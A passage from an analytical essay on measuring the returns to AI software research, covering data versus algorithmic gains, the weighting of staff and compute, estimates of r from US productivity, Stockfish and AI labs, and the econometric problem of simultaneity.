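Cunningham and colleagues summarize these experiments as progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at frontier scale. In the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the total saving between 2012 and 2023 is about 76x at small scale, which is still 1.5x a year, and 3,360x at frontier scale, which is 2.1x a year rather than 2.5x. The frontier figure depends on extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the measured error at the small end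 fixed, the frontier total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.75x to 2.6x a year.

Even with perfect measurements, the estimated rate of software progress depends on which older method an analyst uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same extra technique, worth a constant factor of two. The series improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

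Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress usually credited to algorithms comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training models with publicly known methods from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years. They used up to 10^19 operations, far below the frontier, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

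Multiplying those gains would give 44x, but Patel and Han found a joint gain of 1.57x a year, which is only about 15x over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because the two effects roughly add up in benchmark scores. In compute savings, the effects overlap a lot, much as the algorithmic changes did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A forecaster who multiplies separately measured improvements will therefore overestimate the rate of progress.

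It is unclear how far the data result applies at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better datasets gave a gain of at most about 3x, but they call this highly uncertain and ran no experiments on it. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. They also suspect that much of the work on methods served to make larger training runs possible at all. Patel and Han's benchmarks also favor some kinds of text over others. Their evidence is still more direct, at least at small scale, and it indicates that data was the larger contributor there.

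Whether a gain comes from an algorithm or a dataset doesn't matter for r, provided that measured effort I includes the effort behind the gain, which it often doesn't. Ho notes that Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. A lab's purchases from such a company appear in neither its headcount nor its compute. If these purchases grow faster than staff and compute, measured effort grows more slowly than actual effort, and the estimate of r is too high.

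Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also lead analysts to undercount compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so they attribute part of the gain from the larger model's compute to software progress.

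### Papers, staff and compute

Research effort has no natural unit, and each available measure is imperfect. Counts of published papers go back decades and cover whole fields, but they miss unpublished work and the compute behind each paper. Headcounts cover unpublished work, but they include salespeople and lawyers, and published figures for their growth differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 2x to 3x a year at frontier labs from 2023 to 2025, while Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6x for OpenAI.

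Compute has a physical unit, but labs also use it to train and serve their products. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Josh You, 2025), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimates that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similar proportions at Chinese companies. This supports using total research compute as a proxy for experiment compute. With experiments already at 90 percent of the total, experiment compute can outgrow it by at most another 11 percent in total. However, the figures don't break down experiments by purpose.

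To combine staff and compute into one measure of effort, an analyst has to know how much each contributes. Economists usually infer this from spending. Suppose a lab wants a certain amount of research effort I at the lowest cost, and pays p_K for a unit of compute K and p_L for a unit of labor L. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on staff, since otherwise the lab could save money by shifting its budget. In symbols,

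$$p_K = \mu\frac{\partial I}{\partial K}, \qquad p_L = \mu\frac{\partial I}{\partial L}$$

where μ is the cost of one more unit of effort. Multiplying each equation by the quantity of its input turns the left sides into total spending. The right sides become μI times the elasticity of effort with respect to that input, which gives

$$\frac{p_K K}{p_K K + p_L L} = \frac{\varepsilon_K}{\varepsilon_K + \varepsilon_L} = \varepsilon_K$$

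The last step assumes that doubling both inputs doubles effort, so the elasticities add up to 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't make the model less general, because I is only an index and λ captures any diminishing returns.

For example, take a lab that spends $67 million on compute and $33 million on staff. One percent more compute costs $0.67 million and one percent more staff costs $0.33 million. If the last dollar is equally useful in both places, the extra compute must add about twice as much effort. The growth of effort is then an average of the growth of the inputs, weighted by their spending shares S:

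$$g_I = S_K g_K + S_L g_L$$

The rule fails when a lab can't buy what it wants at the going price. If chipmakers ration their chips, another chip may be worth far more to the lab than it costs, and the spending share understates the elasticity of compute. Hiring delays have the opposite effect, because a lab that would pay for twice as many good researchers, but needs a year to find and train them, spends less on staff than their value warrants. Both problems are likely in an industry growing this fast, and they may not cancel out. Labs may also misjudge what they need, in which case, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, spending shares reflect what a lab believes about its inputs.

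Another way to measure effort is to start from total research spending and subtract the growth in input prices, but no suitable price index exists for AI research. Compute gets cheaper every year while researchers get more expensive, so a general index of consumer prices or wages would be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs publish their spending together with their own price index.

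AI systems that do research are another input, and the one with the least data. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that research effort is probably growing much faster than before, but they leave AI systems out of their main calculation because no lab has published the share of its spending that goes to them.

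The estimated growth in effort depends heavily on that share. Suppose coding inference went from 0.05 percent to 5 percent of all research spending while other inputs stayed the same. By the spending-share rule, effort would have risen by about 5 percent. If the share instead went from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, effort would have nearly doubled. OpenAI's figure is compatible with both cases, but it suggests that a formula that assumes steady growth fits recent data poorly.

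### Two estimates of r from the same authors

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) estimates r separately from paper counts and from lab inputs, and the results lead to different forecasts.

For the first estimate, Ho and Whitfill counted papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language processing, and combined the counts with existing estimates of software progress. They fitted the Jones equation with Bayesian methods and assumed that software progress had been constant. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9, but they describe the measure as the number of distinct authors, while Ho and Whitfill describe it as the number of papers. The 90 percent interval for language models is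 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the takeoff threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include 1.

Chan and colleagues also report average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by a factor of 2.6. Economists' estimates of λ are well below 1. The estimate for AI is probably higher because paper counts miss much of the growth in effort, especially in compute, which inflates λ, though AI research may actually be different.

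For the second estimate, Ho and Whitfill used the growth ratio with data from OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Compute grew at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. They guessed that compute took between 59 and 75 percent of research spending, and settled on 0.67. Effort growth is then

$$0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85 \approx 1.15$$

With software progress of 1.1 a year, r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. This is the return to raising compute and staff together. In a software-only takeoff, compute stays fixed, so if the Cobb-Douglas form holds, only labor's third of the elasticity counts, and r falls to 0.96 × 0.33, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill make the same adjustment to the estimates from paper counts, which puts all of their central values below 1.

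The paper-based estimate of r for language models is about twice the lab-based one, even though both assume that efficiency roughly triples each year. Since r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, an r of 1.9 would require effort to grow by about 0.58 a year in log terms, half the lab figure. The estimates therefore differ mostly because effort grows by a factor of 1.8 a year in the paper-based estimate and 3.2 in the lab-based one.

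The rate of software progress matters even more. The table keeps effort growth at 1.15 and applies the main estimates in turn.

| Yearly software progress | Source of the rate | r | r with compute fixed (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5x | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale, as Cunningham and colleagues report it | 0.80 | 0.26 |
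| 3x | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5x | Whitfill and colleagues | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 2.0 | 0.66 |

Raising the estimate of software progress from 3x to 10x a year only doubles r, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. Ho writes that this change should raise estimates of r several-fold. With compute fixed, r stays below 1 even at 10x a year. Reaching 1 would take progress of about 33x a year, which is fast but still inside Ho's 80 percent interval.

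The ratio in the 10x row could be too low or too high an estimate of r. If software progress has sped up recently, as Ho thinks possible, growth hasn't been steady and the ratio understates r. But the 10x also includes gains from post-training, which labs achieved partly by buying data that the effort figure omits, and this pushes the ratio up. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

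The input figures affect r less, but changing some of them moves r across 1. Each row of the next table changes one of Ho and Whitfill's values and keeps software progress at 1.1.

| Change | Effort growth | r | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Compute is 59% of spending | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Compute is 75% of spending | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Staff grew 1.6x a year | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.35 |
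| Rationed chips are worth twice their price | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Researchers are worth twice their pay | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.51 |

The spending share barely affects r, because compute and staff grew at broadly similar rates and any average of those rates is about the same. But it has a large effect on r with compute fixed, because labor's share then multiplies the whole result. The share is also easy to misread. Whitfill and colleagues, citing Ho and Whitfill, assign the 0.67 to labor instead of compute, which would raise r with compute fixed from 0.32 to about 0.74 in the calculation above.

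Ho and Whitfill describe their compute growth of 1.3 as coming from OpenAI's annual spending on compute. If this is growth in dollars, computing power grew faster because compute got cheaper. For example, if each dollar bought 30 percent more compute every year, compute grew at about 1.56 and effort at 1.33, and r falls to 0.83.

Spillovers from outside research, by contrast, may well raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than in the labs. If, for example, outside research supplies half of the effort behind a lab's progress and grows at 0.4 a year, total effort grows at about 0.78 a year and r rises from 0.96 to 1.42.

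In this example, a lab that doubles only its own research effort gets a return of 0.71, because its effort is half of the total. The r of 1.42 applies if everyone's research speeds up together. Ho and Whitfill also mention that outside ideas may contribute less than their number suggests, since many may not work at the scale of frontier models. If so, the correction for spillovers is smaller.

### Rerunning old methods

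Despite these problems, AI researchers can run experiments that economists studying firms cannot. No one can rebuild a 1974 chemical plant with the same workers and machines and change only the technology, but Patel and Han could train a 2019 method and a 2025 method on the same data with the same compute, and then switch the data as well. Such an experiment would measure the gain in efficiency directly rather than as a residual, and better labs choosing bigger budgets would not bias the result.

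Experiments can also improve the residual where researchers still need one. Economists calculating productivity usually infer capital's contribution from its share of income. Whitfill and colleagues measured compute's contribution by comparing models that differed in little else, a way of measuring an elasticity that is rarely open to economists. Across 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. It explained 95 percent after they adjusted for how well each model's size was balanced against its training data. The data covered only two model families, however, and there was some sign that returns flatten at the highest levels of compute.

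Rerunning old methods can make them look worse than they were, because they need careful tuning at each size and researchers today know much more about tuning Transformers than LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap between the two. Their models were also small, with at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. A frontier lab could repeat the comparison at a thousand times the scale, which would replace much of the extrapolation with data.

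The denominator of r, which measures research effort, is harder to improve. Researchers can rerun algorithms from 2019, but they can't repeat the research that produced them with twice the staff or half the chips. The labs know what they spent on staff, experiments and inference, and Cunningham and colleagues list that breakdown among the biggest unknowns that companies could feasibly make public.

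## Separating two effects when every series rises together

Suppose the labs published all of it, and someone also found a way to measure software efficiency without error. A forecaster could then calculate r but might still have no idea what λ and β are. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation shows why:

$$\ln g_A = \ln\theta - \beta \ln A + \lambda \ln I$$

Rising effort speeds up progress, while rising efficiency slows it down. When both series grow at constant rates, the two effects cancel, so λg_I = βg_A. The growth ratio came from this equation, but the equation alone cannot determine both exponents. Every pair with λ/β = g_A/g_I fits perfectly, and so does λ = β = 0, where research has no effect on progress.

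### How correlation shrinks a sample

Real series wobble around their trends, and the wobbles are what can separate the exponents. Suppose an analyst has n observations and rescales ln A and ln I so that each has a variance of 1. When the two rise together, a regression can't tell which of them changed the growth rate. It has to estimate β from the part of ln A that ln I doesn't predict, and λ from the part of ln I that ln A doesn't predict. If the correlation between them is ρ, the predictable part has a variance of ρ², which leaves 1 − ρ². With noise of variance s² in the growth rate, the estimates have variances of

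$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda) = \frac{s^2}{n(1-\rho^2)}$$

With uncorrelated series, the variance of the estimate would be s²/n. The correlation therefore reduces precision as much as cutting the sample from n to n(1 − ρ²) would, which is the rule of thumb Erdil and colleagues recommend.

A high correlation affects the estimate of the ratio much less. In the rescaled units, the difference λ − β shows whether the two effects cancel, which determines r, and the sum λ + β shows how strong both effects are. The estimated difference has variance 2s²/(n(1 + ρ)) and the estimated sum has variance 2s²/(n(1 − ρ)), so a high correlation makes only the estimate of the sum imprecise.

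| Correlation ρ | Effective observations out of 67 | Standard error of λ + β, relative to that of λ − β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 0.974 | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.3 | 14 |

### Sixty-seven years of US data

The row for 0.974 describes a real data set. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared US productivity growth with the research effort behind it. They measured effort by dividing national spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. In the 2017 working-paper version, they calculate that effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth fell by a bit less than half, so growth per researcher fell 41-fold.

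To estimate β from this, they set λ at 1. They argue that wages already adjust for less talented recruits, that other values of λ would change only the size of the decline in research productivity, and that economists have no agreed value for it. Setting λ at 1 is reasonable for their question of whether constant effort can sustain exponential growth. With λ at 1, β is about 3.1 and r is about 0.32. When they use two other wage series in the online appendix (2019), β falls to 2.5 or 2.6 and r rises to about 0.4.

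Without the assumption about λ, the data provide very little information for separating the exponents. The annual series runs from 1948 to 2014, and over those 67 years productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974. For separating the exponents, the 67 observations are therefore worth about three uncorrelated ones. Matching the precision of 67 uncorrelated observations would take about 1,300 years of data with the same correlation.

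Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to these data with λ free. They added random shocks, since US productivity sometimes falls, and looked for the parameters that made the observed path of productivity most likely. They estimated standard errors with a bootstrap, repeating the fit on 100 artificially varied versions of the data.

| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
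| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r | 0.245 | 17.4 |
| r, keeping only fits with λ above 0 | 0.251 (median) | 0.056 |

The standard error of 17.4 should not be taken literally. A ratio of two uncertain numbers can be enormous when the denominator is close to zero, so its true standard error is infinite, and another 100 fits would give a different figure.

The estimate of λ is more worrying because its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.9. Doubling research effort might do nothing, or it might multiply the rate of progress by more than seven. Erdil and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that λ is zero and got a p-value of 0.13. If measured research had no effect, evidence at least this strong for an effect would still turn up about 13 percent of the time. In the bootstrap, 6 of the 100 fits had a negative λ. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure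 of research influences productivity.

With three effective observations, the test would miss most real effects, and the best estimate of λ is well above zero, so the result isn't evidence that research doesn't matter. A defender of Bloom and colleagues can also reply that r is well estimated as long as λ is positive, and Erdil and colleagues agree. Under that assumption, their estimate of r is 0.25, give or take 0.06, which is close to the original 0.32 and far below the takeoff threshold of 1.

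So the defense works for r, but the assumption about λ needs support from another source. The firm studies are one such source, since nearly all of them found that more research goes with more output. That is a reason to believe that λ is positive, but not to set it at 1.

### What counts as research

A failed significance test could also mean that the analyst measured the wrong input. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make this criticism in detail for Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues' headline result is that research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the pace of doubling stayed the same.

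Guzey and colleagues start from Bloom and colleagues' own adjustment, which counts only the share of each firm's research that concerns semiconductors and reduces the increase in research effort to eightfold. If half of that research now goes into solar cells, sensors and other uses, the increase is fourfold. If talented people have also left for software, so that the average chip researcher produces a quarter as many ideas as before, effort hasn't increased at all.

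The measure can also move the other way. Counting only Intel, which was tiny in 1971, gives an increase of almost 350-fold. With chip density growing 35 percent a year throughout, the growth ratio turns these figures into very different values of r:

| What counts as effort on Moore's law | Increase, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's semiconductor research | 347x | 2.6 |
| Research by the main chip firms and equipment makers | 18x | 5.2 |
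| The same firms, semiconductor share only | 8x | 7.2 |
| After removing other uses of semiconductors | 4x | 10.9 |
| After also adjusting for lost talent | 1x | no finite value |

Because r depends on the logarithm of the increase in measured effort, r differs less than threefold between the Intel row and the eightfold row, even though the increases differ 43-fold. But r rises without limit as the growth in measured effort approaches zero.

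Guzey and colleagues say they find the last row implausible and include it only to show how fragile the headline result is. In a reply printed with their essay, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the number of equally good researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. This is a good argument that effort rose, but it doesn't settle whether r for chips is 5 or 10.

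The measure of output matters too. Guzey and colleagues note that US productivity fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold. An output measure that falls in an economic crisis adds noise unrelated to research, and the variance formula shows that this noise makes the estimate less precise, just as a smaller sample would. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes a study that followed US firms' patents for 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input increased. By that measure ideas haven't become harder to find, although patents have the problems described earlier.

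Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's productivity growth by the same year's researchers, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years. A fixed delay matters little for r if effort grows steadily, because effort five years ago is then today's effort times a constant, which θ absorbs. But estimating λ and β separately requires matching each fluctuation in effort with the fluctuation in progress it caused, and the wrong delay mismatches them.

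### A chess engine with better data

Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013. Each version has an Elo rating, which measures playing strength, and the developers know how much strength extra computing time adds. Erdil and colleagues could therefore convert rating gains into gains in software efficiency, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers test proposed changes.

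The dataset had 255 observations of efficiency and daily data on effort. The fitted estimates were β = 0.476 (standard error 0.066), λ = 0.392 (0.079) and r = 0.825 (0.15). The p-value for the hypothesis that testing has no effect was 0.004.

The standard error of λ is about a tenth of what it is in the US data. Having 255 observations instead of 66 pairs of successive years explains only a factor of two, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. The remaining factor of about five has to come from less noise and from effort varying more independently of efficiency. The number of daily tests rose and fell while efficiency kept climbing, so the two were much less correlated than in the US series.

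The same data show how far off the growth ratio can be as an estimate of r. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so an analyst who assumed steady growth would have put r at 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, which is slightly below 1. With the fitted exponents, testing that grows 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Stockfish's efficiency was therefore growing much faster than its steady rate, and that growth was slowing. The gap between the actual and steady rates would take a little over three years to halve.

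The estimate isn't clearly below 1, however. If the error is roughly normal, the true value has about a 12 percent chance of exceeding 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes this research, describes the result as weak evidence against accelerating progress, provided AI research resembles work on chess engines.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these estimates. In 2020, Stockfish's efficiency jumped when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues allowed for sudden jumps in the model, but they warn that the assumed form of the noise can change the estimates substantially. They also fitted models to the first 80 percent of the data, a cutoff they chose to include the 2020 jump, and tested them on the rest. The model with λ free gave the held-out data a likelihood about 16 times higher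 than a model with λ set to zero, which is a modest advantage over some 50 observations. Developers may also run more tests when progress looks promising, which would bias the estimate of λ.

### Fits to a single observation

Most kinds of software lack records like Stockfish's. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years and yearly counts of the authors who published on the subject. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data (the prior) and narrows it according to how well each value explains the data.

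Their priors for λ and β were separate but identical distributions over positive numbers, each with a median of 1 and a very long upper tail. Together these imply a prior for r with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.027 to 37.5. The table shows the medians after updating, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints.

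| Software | Efficiency doubles every | r | Growth ratio | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 | 2.14 (0.39–11.31) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) |

One observation narrows the interval for r a lot. In computer vision, the top of the 90 percent interval was 1,400 times the bottom before the update and three times the bottom after it. The interval for λ narrowed much less, from a factor of about 160 to a factor of 21. This is expected, because a single growth rate constrains the ratio r but constrains either exponent very little.

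The prior therefore mostly determines the medians for λ. The same applies to the average λ of 1.40 from Ho and Whitfill's paper counts, if their priors were similar, since they also assumed a constant rate of software progress. That figure doesn't show that AI researchers working in parallel help each other more than they get in each other's way. The method also can't detect a useless input measure, because the prior allows only positive values of λ.

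Even the estimates of r depend partly on the prior. The model requires a rough value for the normal rate of progress, and Erdil and colleagues set this with the growth ratio, so that steady growth in both series would be the typical case. They note that this choice has a large effect. If observed progress is much slower than the prior implies, the model attributes part of the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers the estimate of r.

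In computer vision and reinforcement learning, the medians are very close to the growth ratio. But in Stockfish the growth ratio was almost three times too high. The same error in computer vision would put the true r at about 0.5, well outside the interval in the table. We can't check whether that error occurred there with only one observation. Erdil and colleagues also say that their intervals don't capture all the uncertainty.

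### Why the ratio is not enough for speed

A forecaster who only wants to know whether progress will accelerate might be satisfied with r. Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts for a compute slowdown are another case where r is enough. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments and compute for training grow at similar rates, and get

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma(1+r)\,g_{\text{compute}}$$

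where γ is again the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more training compute. The exponents appear only as a ratio, so halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of the time horizon, whatever λ is. (If human researchers also contribute and their numbers keep growing as before, they estimate a drop of about 45 percent instead.)

Takeoff forecasts need more than this. When AI does all the research and compute isn't a bottleneck, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it doubles once A has risen by a factor of

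$$2^{1/(\lambda-\beta)}$$

Both columns of the next table have an r of 1.4.

| | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 | λ = 2.8, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain needed before growth doubles | 32x | 2.4x |
| Time until growth doubles, if efficiency triples yearly at the start | 2.3 years | 7 months |
| Speed-up from a sudden tenfold rise in effort | 5x | 630x |

No regression on two steadily growing series could distinguish these columns. A λ of 2.8 is well inside all four intervals from the single-observation fits, though it may look extreme. If r for computer vision is 1.44, efficiency might have to rise anywhere from 1.5-fold to about 2,600-fold before growth doubles, based on the interval for λ alone.

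The last row also depends on how suddenly effort rises. Bloom and colleagues expect λ to be lower in the short run, because a sudden expansion leads to more duplicated work than a gradual one. If they are right, even a perfect estimate of λ from decades of gradual growth would overstate the immediate effect of automating research.

### Whether AI data can do better

AI has an advantage over national productivity because everything changes much faster. The US series contains little usable movement, since productivity typically differs by only about 6 percent from the level that research effort predicts. If AI software efficiency tripled every year for ten years and had an even higher correlation with effort, 0.99, it would typically differ from the predicted level by a factor of about 1.6. With the same noise in growth rates, ten such yearly readings would give an estimate of β nearly three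 times as precise as the whole US series gives.

However, nobody can measure AI software efficiency to within a factor of 1.6, and published estimates of a single year's progress differ by more than that. Much of the apparent change in efficiency would be measurement error, which a regression would treat as real changes in A. Better measurement would therefore help here even more than it helps with r.

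Sudden changes in inputs probably offer the best chance of separating the two effects. If a lab's effort triples within a few months, its rate of progress should rise by a factor of 3^λ, which is 1.55 if λ is 0.4 and 3 if λ is 1. Efficiency hardly changes in so short a time, so β hardly affects the comparison. If an analyst can measure the rate of progress before and after the jump with an error of 30 percent each time, the estimate of λ has a standard error of about 0.4 for a threefold jump and 0.2 for a tenfold jump. An analyst could estimate λ more precisely from two or three clean tenfold jumps than from decades of steady growth.

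Clean jumps may be rare, though. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute that runs coding models looks like one, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much total effort rose. New effort also takes time to produce results, so an analyst who measures the results too early would underestimate λ.

A sharp slowdown in input growth would also provide information about λ that years of uninterrupted growth had not, because λ affects how quickly progress would slow. If growth in effort halved, from 1.15 a year to 0.58, growth in efficiency would eventually halve too. Half of that adjustment would take about 0.7 years if λ is 1 and 3.5 years if λ is 0.2.

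More frequent measurement helps only if the inputs fluctuate. Weekly readings of two smooth curves are as correlated as yearly ones, and their errors tend to persist from week to week, so the extra readings add little information. Errors are also larger relative to the changes being measured over short intervals. Software efficiency that triples every year grows by about 10 percent a month, so if each reading has an independent error of 10 percent, the error in a monthly change is larger than the change. Stockfish's developers can test a new version against an old one at any time, but estimates of AI progress depend on occasional releases of models with known compute.

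Comparing labs may only provide more estimates of r. If ten labs each grow steadily at their own pace, an analyst can calculate a growth ratio for each but cannot recover λ from any of them. Comparing a large lab with a small one could reveal more, but only if the two would be equally productive with the same effort and technology. If the analyst allows each lab its own θ, as the firm studies do with their fixed effects, only departures from each lab's trend remain for estimating λ.

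Whitfill and Wu have only 27 lab-years of data, covering four companies over 11 years. Allowing for permanent differences between labs and for events that affect every lab in a given year uses up 14 of these observations, and estimating λ and β uses up two more, leaving 11. The data were also collected for a different purpose. They include each lab's staff, research compute and prices, which can help to estimate σ, but no separate measure of each lab's software efficiency. Such a measure would be hard to construct while labs keep adopting each other's ideas.

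Labs could supply some of the missing variation by publishing more detailed records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report spending on inference compute by domain and over time. If a lab's spending on AI coders surged in one research area months before it did in another, an analyst could compare the two areas under the same management and with much the same technology. The comparison would still mislead if the lab had chosen the first area because a breakthrough there already looked likely.

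## Inputs the labs choose, and what experiments can show

When a lab moves its AI coders to the area where a breakthrough looks likely, spending and progress there will rise together, even if the extra spending does very little. Economists call this problem simultaneity. It arises because the people who choose the inputs can see some causes of the output that the analyst can't.

Suppose λ is 1/2 and a lab's software efficiency is growing at 40 percent a year. Its researchers then find a promising idea, such as a new way to train models to reason. With no change in effort, the idea would raise growth to 60 percent. The lab quadruples its effort to pursue the idea, which doubles that rate to 120 percent. An analyst who knows nothing about the idea sees four times the effort and three times the growth, and calculates λ as ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79.

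The size of the bias depends on how labs choose their effort. Write growth as g = θI^λ, where θ now stands for how promising the research is at the moment, and ignore changes in A. If a unit of effort costs p and a unit of growth is worth V to the lab, the lab does best by raising effort until the last unit only just pays for itself:

$$\lambda V\theta I^{\lambda-1} = p$$

Multiplying both sides by I gives λVg = pI, so growth is proportional to effort. If only the promise of the research varies, a regression of log growth on log effort will therefore return exactly 1, whatever λ is. If effort also varies for outside reasons, the regression returns

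$$\hat\lambda = (1-s)\lambda + s$$

where s is the share of the variation in log effort that comes from labs responding to promise. With a true λ of 0.2 and an s of one half, the estimate is 0.6.

The bias can also run the other way. Suppose the easy ideas run out, so that growth would fall from 40 to 10 percent if effort stayed the same. To keep up with a rival, the lab quadruples its effort, which raises growth to 20 percent. The analyst sees four times the effort and half the original growth, and estimates λ at −0.5. Labs probably do some of both, so knowing that simultaneity exists isn't enough to correct a published estimate.

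Using the growth ratio to estimate r doesn't avoid the problem. If research becomes more promising at a steady rate g_θ for reasons outside measured effort, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{g_A}{g_I} = r + \frac{g_\theta}{\beta g_I}$$

If β is 1/2, effort grows at 1.15 a year and promise at 0.1, the ratio overstates r by 0.17, so a true r of 0.9 would be estimated as 1.07.

AI labor makes simultaneity worse, because researchers use AI more when it gets better. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values that use at the prices outside customers pay. If we regressed progress on agent use, the estimated effect of the agents would include the effect of whatever had improved the models.

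### What economists tried

Economists have known about simultaneity since at least 1944, when Jacob Marschak and William Andrews described it for ordinary production. Zvi Griliches and Jacques Mairesse reviewed attempts to correct for it in *Production Functions: The Search for Identification* (1998).

The simplest remedy is a fixed effect for each firm, which assumes that some firms have better prospects than others but that the differences never change. Griliches and Mairesse found that this often produced small, insignificant coefficients on capital and implausibly low returns to scale. Errors in the records explain part of this, as they do in the research regressions. For AI labs the assumption is doubtful, since a promising idea can change a lab's prospects in a single quarter.

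Other studies used lagged inputs. If a firm set its earlier budgets before it learned this year's news, those budgets can't be a response to it. The analyst therefore uses only the part of this year's change in inputs that earlier inputs predict. But research budgets change slowly and somewhat unpredictably, so the level two years ago is a poor predictor of this year's change, and the resulting estimates are unstable. Richard Blundell and Stephen Bond got more plausible results in 2000 by also using past changes to predict current levels, which requires the further assumption that the changes are unrelated to a firm's permanent advantages. Good ideas also last for more than a year, so if a lab already knew last year about most of this year's opportunities, last year's budget reflects them too.

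Control functions are meant to recover a firm's private information from its behavior. In a 1996 study of American telecommunications equipment makers, Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes reasoned that a firm with better prospects invests more, so they inferred each firm's prospects from its investment and included the estimate in the regression. The method assumes that investment always rises with prospects and doesn't depend on anything else the analyst can't see. James Levinsohn and Amil Petrin later used purchases of materials instead, because many plants report no investment in a given year. Daniel Ackerberg, Kevin Caves and Garth Frazer pointed out in 2015 that if a firm hires in response to the same prospects, its investment or materials purchases already predict its workforce, and no independent variation remains for estimating what labor contributes.

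An AI lab's chip orders would be the natural proxy, but they also depend on how much money the lab has raised and how many chips its suppliers will sell it. In addition, compute is one of the inputs whose effect the analyst wants to measure.

Griliches and Mairesse concluded that economists had relied on smaller and smaller parts of their data in trying to avoid simultaneity. Changes in input prices are a more promising source of variation. Whitfill and Wu used them in their study of four labs, but to estimate σ rather than λ.

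### When a rule changes the budget

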